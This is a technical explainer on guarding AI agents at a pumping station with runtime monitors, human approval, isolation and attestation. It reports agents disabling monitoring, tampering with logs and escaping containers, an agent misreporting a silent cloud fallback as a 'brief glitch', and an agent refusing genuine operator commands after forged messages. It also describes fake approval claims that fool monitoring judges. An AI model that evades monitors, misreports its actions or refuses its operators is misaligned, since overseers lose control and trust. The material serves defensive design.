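*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines when it is too late for the simple controller to take over, which is when the plant's state is no longer recoverable. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety limits, and an admissible state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the plant within those limits from then on. A pipe at 5.9 bar with a limit of 6 bar is in an admissible state, but that state isn't recoverable if the pressure will pass 6 bar before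 the valve can close.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) states the switching condition formally. Let x be the current state, u the command that the agent proposes, η the time until the next check, U the unsafe states and R the recoverable ones. The decision module must switch if

Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅ or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

If a command cannot lead to an unsafe state before the next check, and cannot leave the plant in an unrecoverable state at that check, the plant stays safe until then and the simple controller can still take over at that point. The same argument applies at every later check, so a plant that starts in a recoverable state remains safe.

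Suppose the pipe below valve 3 must stay below 6 bar. With the valve open, the pressure rises by at most r = 0.1 bar a second. The simple controller takes T = 8 seconds to close the valve, because closing it faster could cause a pressure surge, and the decision module checks once a second. In the worst case, the pressure rises at the full rate until the valve is shut, so the module must switch if

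p + r(η + T) ≥ 6

or p ≥ 6 − 0.1 × (1 + 8) = 5.1 bar. At 5.09 bar the agent may continue. One second later the pressure is at most 5.19 bar, the simple controller takes over, and the pressure peaks at no more than 5.99 bar. A sensor that could read 0.1 bar too low would bring the threshold down to 5.0 bar. The decision module should also return control only at a clearly lower pressure, perhaps 4.5 bar, or the two controllers could alternate every few seconds.

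The threshold depends heavily on how the valve closes. If the rate of rise fell evenly to zero during closing, the pressure would rise by only 0.4 bar in that time and the agent could continue up to 5.5 bar. But many valves cut off most of the flow only near the end of their travel, so an engineer would have to measure the valve's behavior first. With a valve that takes a minute to close, the calculation gives a threshold of 6 − 6.1 bar, which is below zero. The simple controller could then never guarantee recovery, and the station would need a relief valve or a fast pump cut-off.

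A monitor with a fixed threshold needs little computation but often takes control earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the alternative of computing the reachable states while the plant runs, which gives the complex controller more freedom but needs more computing power. Some of these designs test each sequence of commands and use a stored safe sequence if the test takes too long. For a single valve, a fixed threshold is probably good enough.

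*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly. If they shared a computer with the agent, one operating-system crash could stop all three. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves the simple controller and the decision module to a separate chip. At the station, both could run in the controller at the valve.

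The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, in service since 2014, works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system's safety controller performs a predefined roll and pull-up. Intervening too early takes control from a pilot who is flying low on purpose, while intervening too late lets the aircraft hit the ground. The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collisions", so they made the system wait until almost the last moment and accepted that it would not prevent every crash.

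At the assumed rate of rise, 5.1 bar is also the highest pressure at which switching is still safe. Switching at 4.5 bar would protect against a wrong estimate of that rate but would interrupt the agent more often. Station operators can tolerate more needless interventions than fighter pilots can, since closing a valve early rarely endangers anyone.

### Asking a person

Asking is useful if the person knows something that the monitor doesn't and the situation stays tolerable until the answer arrives. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to give one of three verdicts on each proposed action: execute, ask or refuse. It refuses if that is the most probable verdict. Otherwise it compares the other two probabilities and executes the action only if

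p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask)) ≥ τ

If the model gives 55% to "execute", 35% to "ask" and 10% to "refuse", the share of "execute" within "execute" and "ask" combined is 0.61. The action goes ahead if the threshold τ is 0.5, but the monitor asks a person first if τ is 0.68. An operator can therefore make the monitor more cautious by raising τ, without retraining it. Changing τ never overrides a refusal.

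Safety Sentry gave the right verdict in 91% of 1,436 test cases from business software. It produced needless questions for 5.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead, and executed 5.0% of those that needed a question. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 73%, but it had not been trained on this labelling scheme. Two language models wrote the labels, and Chen and colleagues checked those in the test set. On an email service absent from the training data, a case closer to R4, accuracy fell to 85% and the rate of needless questions rose to 16.5%.

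Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, an agent that takes four actions a minute around the clock, nearly all of them harmless, would send the station's operator about 290 needless questions a day, or one every five minutes. Chen and colleagues warn that routine interruptions train people to approve the most important alerts without checking them. The station should therefore use such a model only for the few actions that fixed rules cannot judge, such as sending free-text messages to outsiders.

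Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds per step on a server graphics card, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself. The operator needs additional time to respond. If the pressure is 4.1 bar and rising by 0.1 bar a second, the simple controller has to take over after ten seconds. Safety Sentry would use 1.57 of those seconds, leaving the operator about eight to notice the question, understand it and answer.

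The framework by Qin and colleagues offers five forms of human authority. A person can approve every action beforehand, approve only high-risk ones, interrupt at any time, take direct control, or review the record afterwards. In a simulation, the framework blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without the override function it blocked none. This result was almost guaranteed, because no other part of the framework checked for approval. The simulation also drew the approvals at random, so it did not test how well people decide.

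If an action fails or the monitor interrupts it, the framework's recovery function can retry a limited number of times, return to an earlier safe state, switch to a lower-risk mode or request a human takeover. The framework recovered from 90.7% of simulated failures, compared with 33.4% for an agent without it. Returning to an earlier state worked in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some actions cannot be undone. At the station, for example, closing valve 3 reverses the command to open it but does not bring the water back. These figures are weak evidence of how real machines would perform, because the simulation assigned a success rate to each attempt.

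### When nobody answers

Every question the monitor sends about a blocked action needs a deadline and a default to apply if nobody answers in time. The deadline is the last moment at which the default can still work. For an overpressure, that is when the pressure reaches 5.1 bar. For a gasket order, the deadline can be the next morning, and the default is to leave the order unsent. If the link is down and nobody on site can answer, the monitor should apply the default at once and queue the question.

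A lack of response should never count as approval. If valve 3 closes because nobody answered, it should close under a rule that the operator wrote beforehand. That rule must also cover faults in the approval request. For example, Codex does not support the "ask" answer and lets the call through.

A late answer can be dangerous too. If the operator takes twenty minutes to approve an opening, the pressure may have changed and the lease may have expired. The approval should apply only to that request, and the monitor should repeat all its other checks before releasing the command.

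### Stopping the agent

Stopping the agent is safe if the plant can run without it. An agent that stops halfway through a sequence may leave a pump running against a shut valve, so the simple controller has to take over before the agent is stopped. Pausing the agent is often better than ending its process, because pausing preserves its state for an engineer to examine. In either case, the monitor must keep checking scripts that the agent scheduled earlier.

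An agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions has more chances to get one through, which is one reason to stop it. If the monitor misses 5% of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in 20 attempts is 64%. Stopping the agent after three blocks lowers that chance to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

The same rule would also stop some well-behaved agents. At a false-block rate of 1.2%, about 12% of tasks with 100 permitted actions would have three or more false blocks. The monitor could count only blocks under R1 to R3, where it makes few errors, and refer repeated blocks under R4 to a person.

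### Failing open or failing closed, one action at a time

Sometimes the monitor cannot reach a decision at all, because it has crashed, lost a sensor or run out of time. The framework by Qin and colleagues then fails closed and halts all actions. They concede that this may itself cause failures when time is critical. A whole station that fails open would be worse, since the agent could then spend money and send personal data unchecked. The operator can avoid both problems by choosing separately for each action:

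| Proposed action | If the monitor cannot decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open valve 3 | Block | An opening at the wrong pressure can damage the pipe, and staff can use the key switch |
| Close valve 3 | Allow | A delay can burst the pipe, while a needless closure interrupts the supply |
| Order a part | Block and queue | The order can usually wait until morning |
| Send a fixed alarm text to the duty engineer | Allow | The text contains no personal data |
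| Send free text to an outsider | Block and queue | Nobody can recall the message |

The first two rows depend on the site. If the lower town can lose pressure within seconds, the simple controller should also be able to open the valve.

The table does not cover expired leases because the monitor can decide those cases by applying R3, which requires it to block the action. R3 still needs a separate exception for protective closings.

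Failing open also has to work when the monitor has crashed and cannot issue a permit. The valve controller must therefore accept "close valve 3" without a permit but still reject "open valve 3" without one. This gives up complete mediation for closings, so a faulty agent, or an attacker who controls it, could shut the valve at any time. The controller can limit the damage by always closing the valve slowly and sending an alarm whenever it acts without a permit.

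## Attacks on the monitor itself

If the monitor crashes, the valve controller still rejects "open valve 3", so crashing the monitor doesn't help an attacker who wants the valve open. Changing the monitor's code, inputs or stored state would help more.

| Part | Possible consequence of a change | Help from physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The monitor allows anything | Large, because an intruder can replace the storage |
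| Rules | R1 lists valve 7 or permits 50 bar | Large, unless the monitor checks signatures |
| Counters and clock | The agent spends another 500 euros, or an expired lease still works | Large, because an intruder can restore old data |
| Sensor inputs | R1 permits an opening at the wrong pressure | Very large, because the sensor and its cable are outside the computer |
| Judge | Personal data leaves under R4 | Small, because the judge's input is text that arrives anyway |
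| Link | Withdrawals and new rules don't arrive | Moderate, because radio interference also works from outside the fence |
| Records | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Moderate, because uploaded entries are out of reach |

### The agent and the outside attacker

The monitored agent has an account on the station's computer, where it can run code, propose thousands of actions and learn from each refusal, but it cannot physically open an equipment cabinet. An outsider has no such account but may be able to visit the building while it is unattended. An outsider can also plant text that the agent reads, and the agent may then carry out the attack through its own account.

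Zhan and colleagues consider three threats in their home-automation testbed: attackers with network access, attackers holding one of the devices, such as a stolen phone, and rogue agents among the legitimate ones. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) goes further, assuming that the agent has taken over its own operating system and that the host computer's software may be helping it. The paper cites reviews of incidents in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, and audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

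Airlock's guarantees don't cover physical attacks. Zhan and colleagues' threat model for Edge Skillguard likewise excludes a supply-chain compromise of the computer that controls the actuator. The station therefore also needs a locked cabinet, a door alarm and a protected sensor cable. A signed pressure reading proves which sensor sent it, but not that the sensor is still attached to the right pipe. A second sensor would help, as would checking that the pressure below valve 3 changes when the valve moves.

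### Separating the monitor from the agent

The separation with the least overhead is to run the monitor as its own process under its own account. The agent then cannot edit the monitor's files or memory, and the extra computation is negligible. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a version in which a privileged process loads the enforcement engine and the owner's rules into the kernel before the agent starts. The agent can later add rules for itself but cannot weaken the earlier ones. In *Governable AI* (2025), the kernel lets only the monitor open the actuator's port. A test process that tried to open it received an error, and according to the paper, even administrator rights would not have given it access.

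All of this depends on the kernel, so an agent that finds a flaw in it can change the monitor too. A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can give the agent and the monitor separate kernels, but then the operator has to trust the hypervisor. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture reduces the amount of code the operator has to trust. It is a *trusted execution environment*, in which hardware hides a program's memory from the rest of the computer. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the hypervisor at about 300,000 lines of code and the firmware trusted in its place at about 27,000.

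AgenTEE runs an agent and its language model in separate protected virtual machines. Queries were at most 5.15% slower than when both ran as ordinary processes, and at most 2.53% slower than when they ran in ordinary virtual machines. AgenTEE protects the components from each other and from the host, but it does not place a monitor between the agent and the outside world.

Airlock does. The agent's virtual machine has no network or storage device that it can use directly. It passes each file or network request through shared memory to a second virtual machine, where the monitor checks the request and carries it out. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with these mean times:

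| Part of the task | Agent and monitor in one virtual machine | Airlock | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% |

The whole task slows down much less because the agent spends over 70% of its time waiting for a language model in the cloud. The delay would hardly matter for valve commands. A 64-byte message and its reply took 31 microseconds between the two machines. But the monitor's machine needed one of the three processor cores and 1 GB of the 3 GB of memory, which is a lot for a small gateway.

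No commercial processor with this architecture was available for either system, so both were tested on a board that imitates it in software. Airlock's trusted part includes its 552-line file-policy engine and the complete Linux kernel that the engine runs on inside the monitor's machine. A flaw in that kernel could expose the monitor to the agent's requests.

Airlock can also protect records from a later takeover of the monitor. It sends them to an append-only service outside the device, so an intruder can add entries but cannot rewrite old ones. Records of file accesses from the last few seconds may still be lost. Each new encrypted web connection must wait for the service to store its record. This delay averaged 259 ms and made tasks another 4% longer. If the service failed, the station could not order through the supplier's website, even if the site was working.

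A separate chip protects the monitor even if the agent takes over the whole station computer. The industrial device by Lanotte and colleagues, which has no internet or USB access, is close to this design. The operator pays for a second controller with its own connection to the pressure sensor, and an engineer may have to visit the site to change a rule. Such a chip suits R1 but would be too small to run R4's judge.

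### Attestation on a small controller

Many cheap controllers have a simpler form of hardware protection called TrustZone-M, which divides one processor into a secure part for a little trusted code and an ordinary part for everything else. According to *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025), some peripherals have no security features, and both parts can access them. If the output that drives valve 3 is one of these peripherals, ordinary software can move the valve without going through the monitor. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) write in *SMARM+* that configuration mistakes and weak key storage have also led to practical attacks on such devices.

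The secure part can also perform *attestation*, which gives headquarters signed evidence about the software on the device. Headquarters sends a random number, and the secure part computes a code from that number, the program memory and a secret key. Headquarters then compares the code with the one it expects. The number is new each time, so an intruder cannot reuse an old code.

A correct attestation answer shows which program was in memory during the measurement, but not that its rules are right. If an engineer types 50 bar instead of 5 into R1 and headquarters signs the file, the station passes attestation and the monitor enforces the wrong limit. An intruder could also exploit a flaw in the approved program after the measurement. Headquarters can limit how long a changed program goes unnoticed by renewing the lease only after a successful attestation, but a failed measurement would then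 also stop the agent.

Attestation can disturb a controller's clock. The secure part usually blocks all interruptions during the measurement, so that malicious code cannot move to memory it has already checked. The ordinary operating system, however, keeps time by counting regular interrupts, or ticks, and the hardware remembers only one missed tick. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, give the number of ticks lost as

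max(0, ⌊(φ + A) / T⌋ − 1)

Here A is the length of the measurement, T is the time between ticks, and φ is the time since the last tick. With a tick every 0.1 ms, measuring 256 KB of memory left the clock 202 or 238 ms behind, depending on the operating system. Installing a 128 KB patch left it about 2.9 seconds behind.

If the station attested at every five-minute renewal and lost 238 ms each time, its clock would fall more than a minute behind each day. To prevent this, Joia Neto and colleagues have the secure part measure the elapsed time and correct the clock and timers before the ordinary software resumes.

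The correction doesn't remove the pause. If the same processor runs the simple controller that closes valve 3, the controller cannot react for 2.9 seconds during a patch. If the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second, the controller would have to switch at about 4.8 bar instead of 5.1. The operator could avoid this by installing patches only while the valve is shut.

SMARM, the method that Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon improve, shortens the pause by measuring memory in blocks and allowing interruptions between them. It keeps the order of the blocks secret, so malicious code cannot determine which blocks have yet to be measured. A single pass still has about a 37% chance of missing malicious code that moves around in memory. Seven passes reduce this to below 0.1% (0.37⁷ ≈ 0.00095) but take seven times as long. Smaller blocks shorten each pause but require more protected memory to store the order.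 The improved versions reduce this memory requirement.

### Start-up, stored data, messages and restarts

*Secure boot* checks the monitor's program each time the device starts. A small piece of fixed code verifies the signature on the next program before running it, and that program does the same for the one after it. This stops an intruder from replacing the monitor on the storage chip. It doesn't protect against flaws in a correctly signed program, and a bad update or a lost signing key can leave the device unable to start.

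Signed rules with version numbers do not protect against an intruder who restores a complete copy of yesterday's storage. The old rules return with the old version number, so the monitor cannot detect the change. The record of today's spending also disappears, so the agent could spend 500 euros again. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that protected virtual machines alone do not prevent this attack, and the team has begun to combine Airlock with a file system that detects it. A simpler device can store the latest version number in a hardware counter that only goes up, but it must have suitable hardware and update the counter at each protected change.

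Messages need protection even on a local network. In Zhan and colleagues' testbed, all 100 commands from well-behaved agents carried complete information about the sender, time and action. But the broker also accepted messages with no sender, messages with a false sender, repeated old messages, and messages sent directly to a safety-critical channel. They recommend, but did not test, a signing key for each agent, single-use numbers to block repeated messages, and lists of who may write to each channel. Computing a signature takes little time, but someone has to install the keys and replace them if they are stolen.

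A single-use approval, like one of Fatmi's permits, must also stay single-use after a crash. The gate in *ZeroGate* (2026) records the approval as used before it sends the request. If the power fails between these two steps, the agent loses the approval without getting the action. For a gasket order, this is better than recording the approval afterwards, when a crash could let the agent reuse it and cause a second delivery.

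A *watchdog* is a timer that restarts the monitor if the monitor stops sending it a regular signal. It helps with crashes and endless loops but not with a compromised monitor that keeps sending the signal. If the cause of a crash, such as a damaged rule file, is still present after the restart, the watchdog will keep restarting the monitor. After a few failures, the watchdog should leave the agent stopped and the simple controller in charge.

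### Why fixed rules are easier to protect than a judge

The part of the monitor that enforces R1 to R3 is small enough to check thoroughly. Its memory can be in 1,004 states (502 spending cases, each with permission either in force or withdrawn), and a test program can try the important requests in each state. No wording in a message can change the limit in R2.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that no output from a language model can cause a denied action to be carried out if the gate is deterministic, is implemented correctly and checks every action. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the engineering work is to make them true.

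Even small rule enforcers can interfere with each other. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) examines 25 enforcers that correct how Android apps use shared resources. When an app stops, one enforcer releases the media player and another stops playback. Each works correctly by itself, but if the player is released first, the stop command is no longer valid and the app fails. The station would have the same problem if one safety function cut power to the valve motor and another needed the motor to close valve 3. To find such conflicts before installation, Riganelli and colleagues combine models of the enforcers, the app and the resources, then search for states that break a rule or leave the system stuck.

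Nobody can search a judge in this way, because it may have billions of parameters and can receive almost any text. It is also harder to isolate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes fitting a language model into a trusted execution environment as a significant engineering challenge, partly because the model needs so much memory. AgenTEE does this with a model of 1 billion parameters, but a chatbot query took nearly five minutes on the prototype board. Even a perfectly isolated judge has to read the message it is judging, which the agent or an attacker may have written.

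### How much manipulated text can raise the risk

Ray tested this weakness by adding a short, fixed claim of prior administrator approval to descriptions of forbidden actions, without changing the actions themselves. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges, and results for the other 3 were inconclusive.

Ray also gives an upper bound on the risk. Suppose an operator has calibrated a judge on ordinary violations so that, over a task of H steps, the chance of at least one forbidden action getting through is at most d. The method allocates a miss risk of d/H to each step. If manipulated input can raise the miss rate by at most h per step, the risk at each step is at most d/H + h. Adding this up over H steps gives

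risk ≤ d + H × h

With d = 0.05, H = 20 and h = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.25. A one-percentage-point increase in the miss rate could therefore raise a 5% risk to as much as 25%. The actual risk may be much lower if the agent rarely proposes forbidden actions.

The operator can restore the 5% target by calibrating the judge to a stricter miss rate of d/H − h. This works only if h is below d/H, which is 0.0025 here. If h were 0.001, the stricter miss rate would be 0.0015 per step. The calibration method would then need at least 666 known violations to avoid blocking everything, compared with 399 without an attacker, and the stricter threshold would usually block more permitted messages.

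The operator also has to know that no manipulation can raise the miss rate by more than h. Tests with known attacks can only establish a minimum for h. Ray measured increases at one threshold with one inserted text, so a better attack might raise the miss rate further. An increase of 0.2 per step is 80 times the limit of 0.0025, and the bound then exceeds 1 and is useless.

A monitor is safer if it relies less on the judge, for example by using fixed forms for orders. It can keep claims of approval out of the judge's input and look up approvals in its own signed records. It cannot keep the message itself out of that input, so a person should review free text sent to outsiders if a leak would be serious.

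### Attacks that cause blocking

An attacker may simply want the station to stop working. In that case, the monitor's caution helps the attacker.

Zhan and colleagues found an example while testing forged messages in their own system. After a series of forgeries, the agent that coordinated the others began to treat all traffic on the channel as suspicious and refused genuine commands from its operator. A person had to confirm the commands through Telegram, a separate messaging service, to restore normal operation. Even obvious forgeries were enough to make the agent distrust the channel.

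This was one observation of one agent, and the agent was not a local monitor. It suggests that a language model should not decide whether a channel is trustworthy. A signature check would reject each forged message and still accept the next genuine one. The operator should also have a second way to reach the station, such as a telephone line or the key switch on the control panel.

Other attacks can block actions without changing any rule. Radio interference can prevent a lease renewal, a damaged sensor can leave R1 without a reading, and a flood of messages can overload the judge. Isolation helps little against these attacks. Airlock does not guarantee protection against denial of service, and the host can still delay or stop both virtual machines.

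Overloading a model can also expose data if its software automatically falls back to a cloud provider. Zhan and colleagues sent an agent 109 KB of sensor data, more than its model could handle. The agent's software switched to a cloud provider without telling anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". If R4's judge had the same fallback, checking a message for personal data could send that data to an outsider. An overloaded judge should block or queue the message instead.

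The monitor fails closed, so each of these faults causes an outage, and the operator has to decide which functions must keep working. When the monitor cannot decide, it already allows the station to close valve 3 and send the fixed alarm text. The station must also be able to receive a withdrawal of permission, and staff must be able to open the valve by hand. None of these four functions should depend on the judge or on a current lease, and those that run on the station's computer need reserved processor time, as R1 does.

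The monitor can also make floods less effective by first running checks that take little compute. It should discard messages with invalid signatures before reading their contents, and limit how many requests each sender can put in the judge's queue. A compromised agent could then fill its own share of the queue but not delay the operator.

### When one update reaches every station

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide outage, with no attacker involved, by sending a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software on Windows computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel so that it can detect and stop attacks. The file caused that part to read beyond the end of its data, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices. Many crashed again at every restart, and staff had to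 repair them by hand.

A local monitor has similar privileges, and its operator may install the same version everywhere. The faulty file was genuine, so checking its origin would not have helped. It was a configuration file, which customers could not delay as they could new versions of Falcon. At the pumping stations, a new list of valves therefore needs as much testing as a new version of the monitor.

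With a *staged release*, an operator with 200 stations could update 2 on the first day, 20 more on the second and the rest on the third. If the update crashes the monitor, only 2 stations need repair. But an urgent correction to R1 would take two days to reach most stations. A malicious update could also behave normally until every station had installed it.

Each station should keep the last version that worked and return to it if the new one fails to start. This conflicts with blocking old versions, because the last working version may contain the flaw the update was meant to fix. The station could allow a return only to the previous version, and only until headquarters confirms the new one. When it restores the old program, it must never restore the old spending total or list of withdrawals.

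Requiring several people to sign each update, such as two out of three, protects against a single stolen key or dishonest employee. It does not help if the signers approve the same faulty file.

These precautions would be harmful if they also applied to withdrawing permission. In the staged release above, most stations would receive a withdrawal two days late, and an agent taking four actions a minute could take 11,520 more in that time. Waiting 20 minutes for a second signature would allow 80 actions. One person should therefore be able to withdraw permission everywhere at once, but anything that gives an agent more freedom should need two signatures and a staged release. Someone with a stolen key could then stop every agent but could not make any of them open a valve. The stations could still close valves and send alarms.

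### One central target or many local ones

A monitor at headquarters is easier to guard than a computer in an unattended building. Specialists can watch it, patch it quickly and control who enters the room. But an attacker who takes it over can control every station. In a February 2026 breach, compromised credentials gave control over about 7,000 DJI robot vacuum cleaners, according to Zhan and colleagues.

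Suppose an operator has 100 stations. In this invented example, attackers have a 2% chance each year of taking over each local monitor, independently of the others, and a 1% chance of taking over a central monitor that covers every station. The operator would lose an average of two stations a year with local monitors and one with a central monitor. Local monitors leave an 87% chance of losing at least one station in a year but practically no chance of losing most of them, while a central monitor leaves a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100.

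The central monitor has the lower average loss in this example, but an operator might still accept more small losses to avoid a very large one. If one station fails, its neighbours can often supply the area, but nobody can replace 100 stations at once. If the stations don't support each other, the lower average matters more.

The takeovers are not really independent, because the stations run the same program and trust the same signing keys. Local monitors add many small targets, but the update service is still a central one. If attackers had a 0.5% chance of taking over every station through that service, the expected loss with local monitors would rise from 2 to about 2.5 stations. The chance of losing every station would be half that of the central design, instead of practically zero.

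The update service is easier to protect than a central monitor, though, because it does not have to answer requests all day. Headquarters can keep the signing keys on a computer without a network connection and use them a few times a month. The service that renews leases must stay online, but headquarters does not have to give it authority to change the rules.

The operator can also limit the damage from a break-in to one station by giving each station its own key. If all the stations shared a key, an intruder who opened a single cabinet could impersonate the other 99. With separate keys, headquarters can cancel the stolen one and leave the rest in service.
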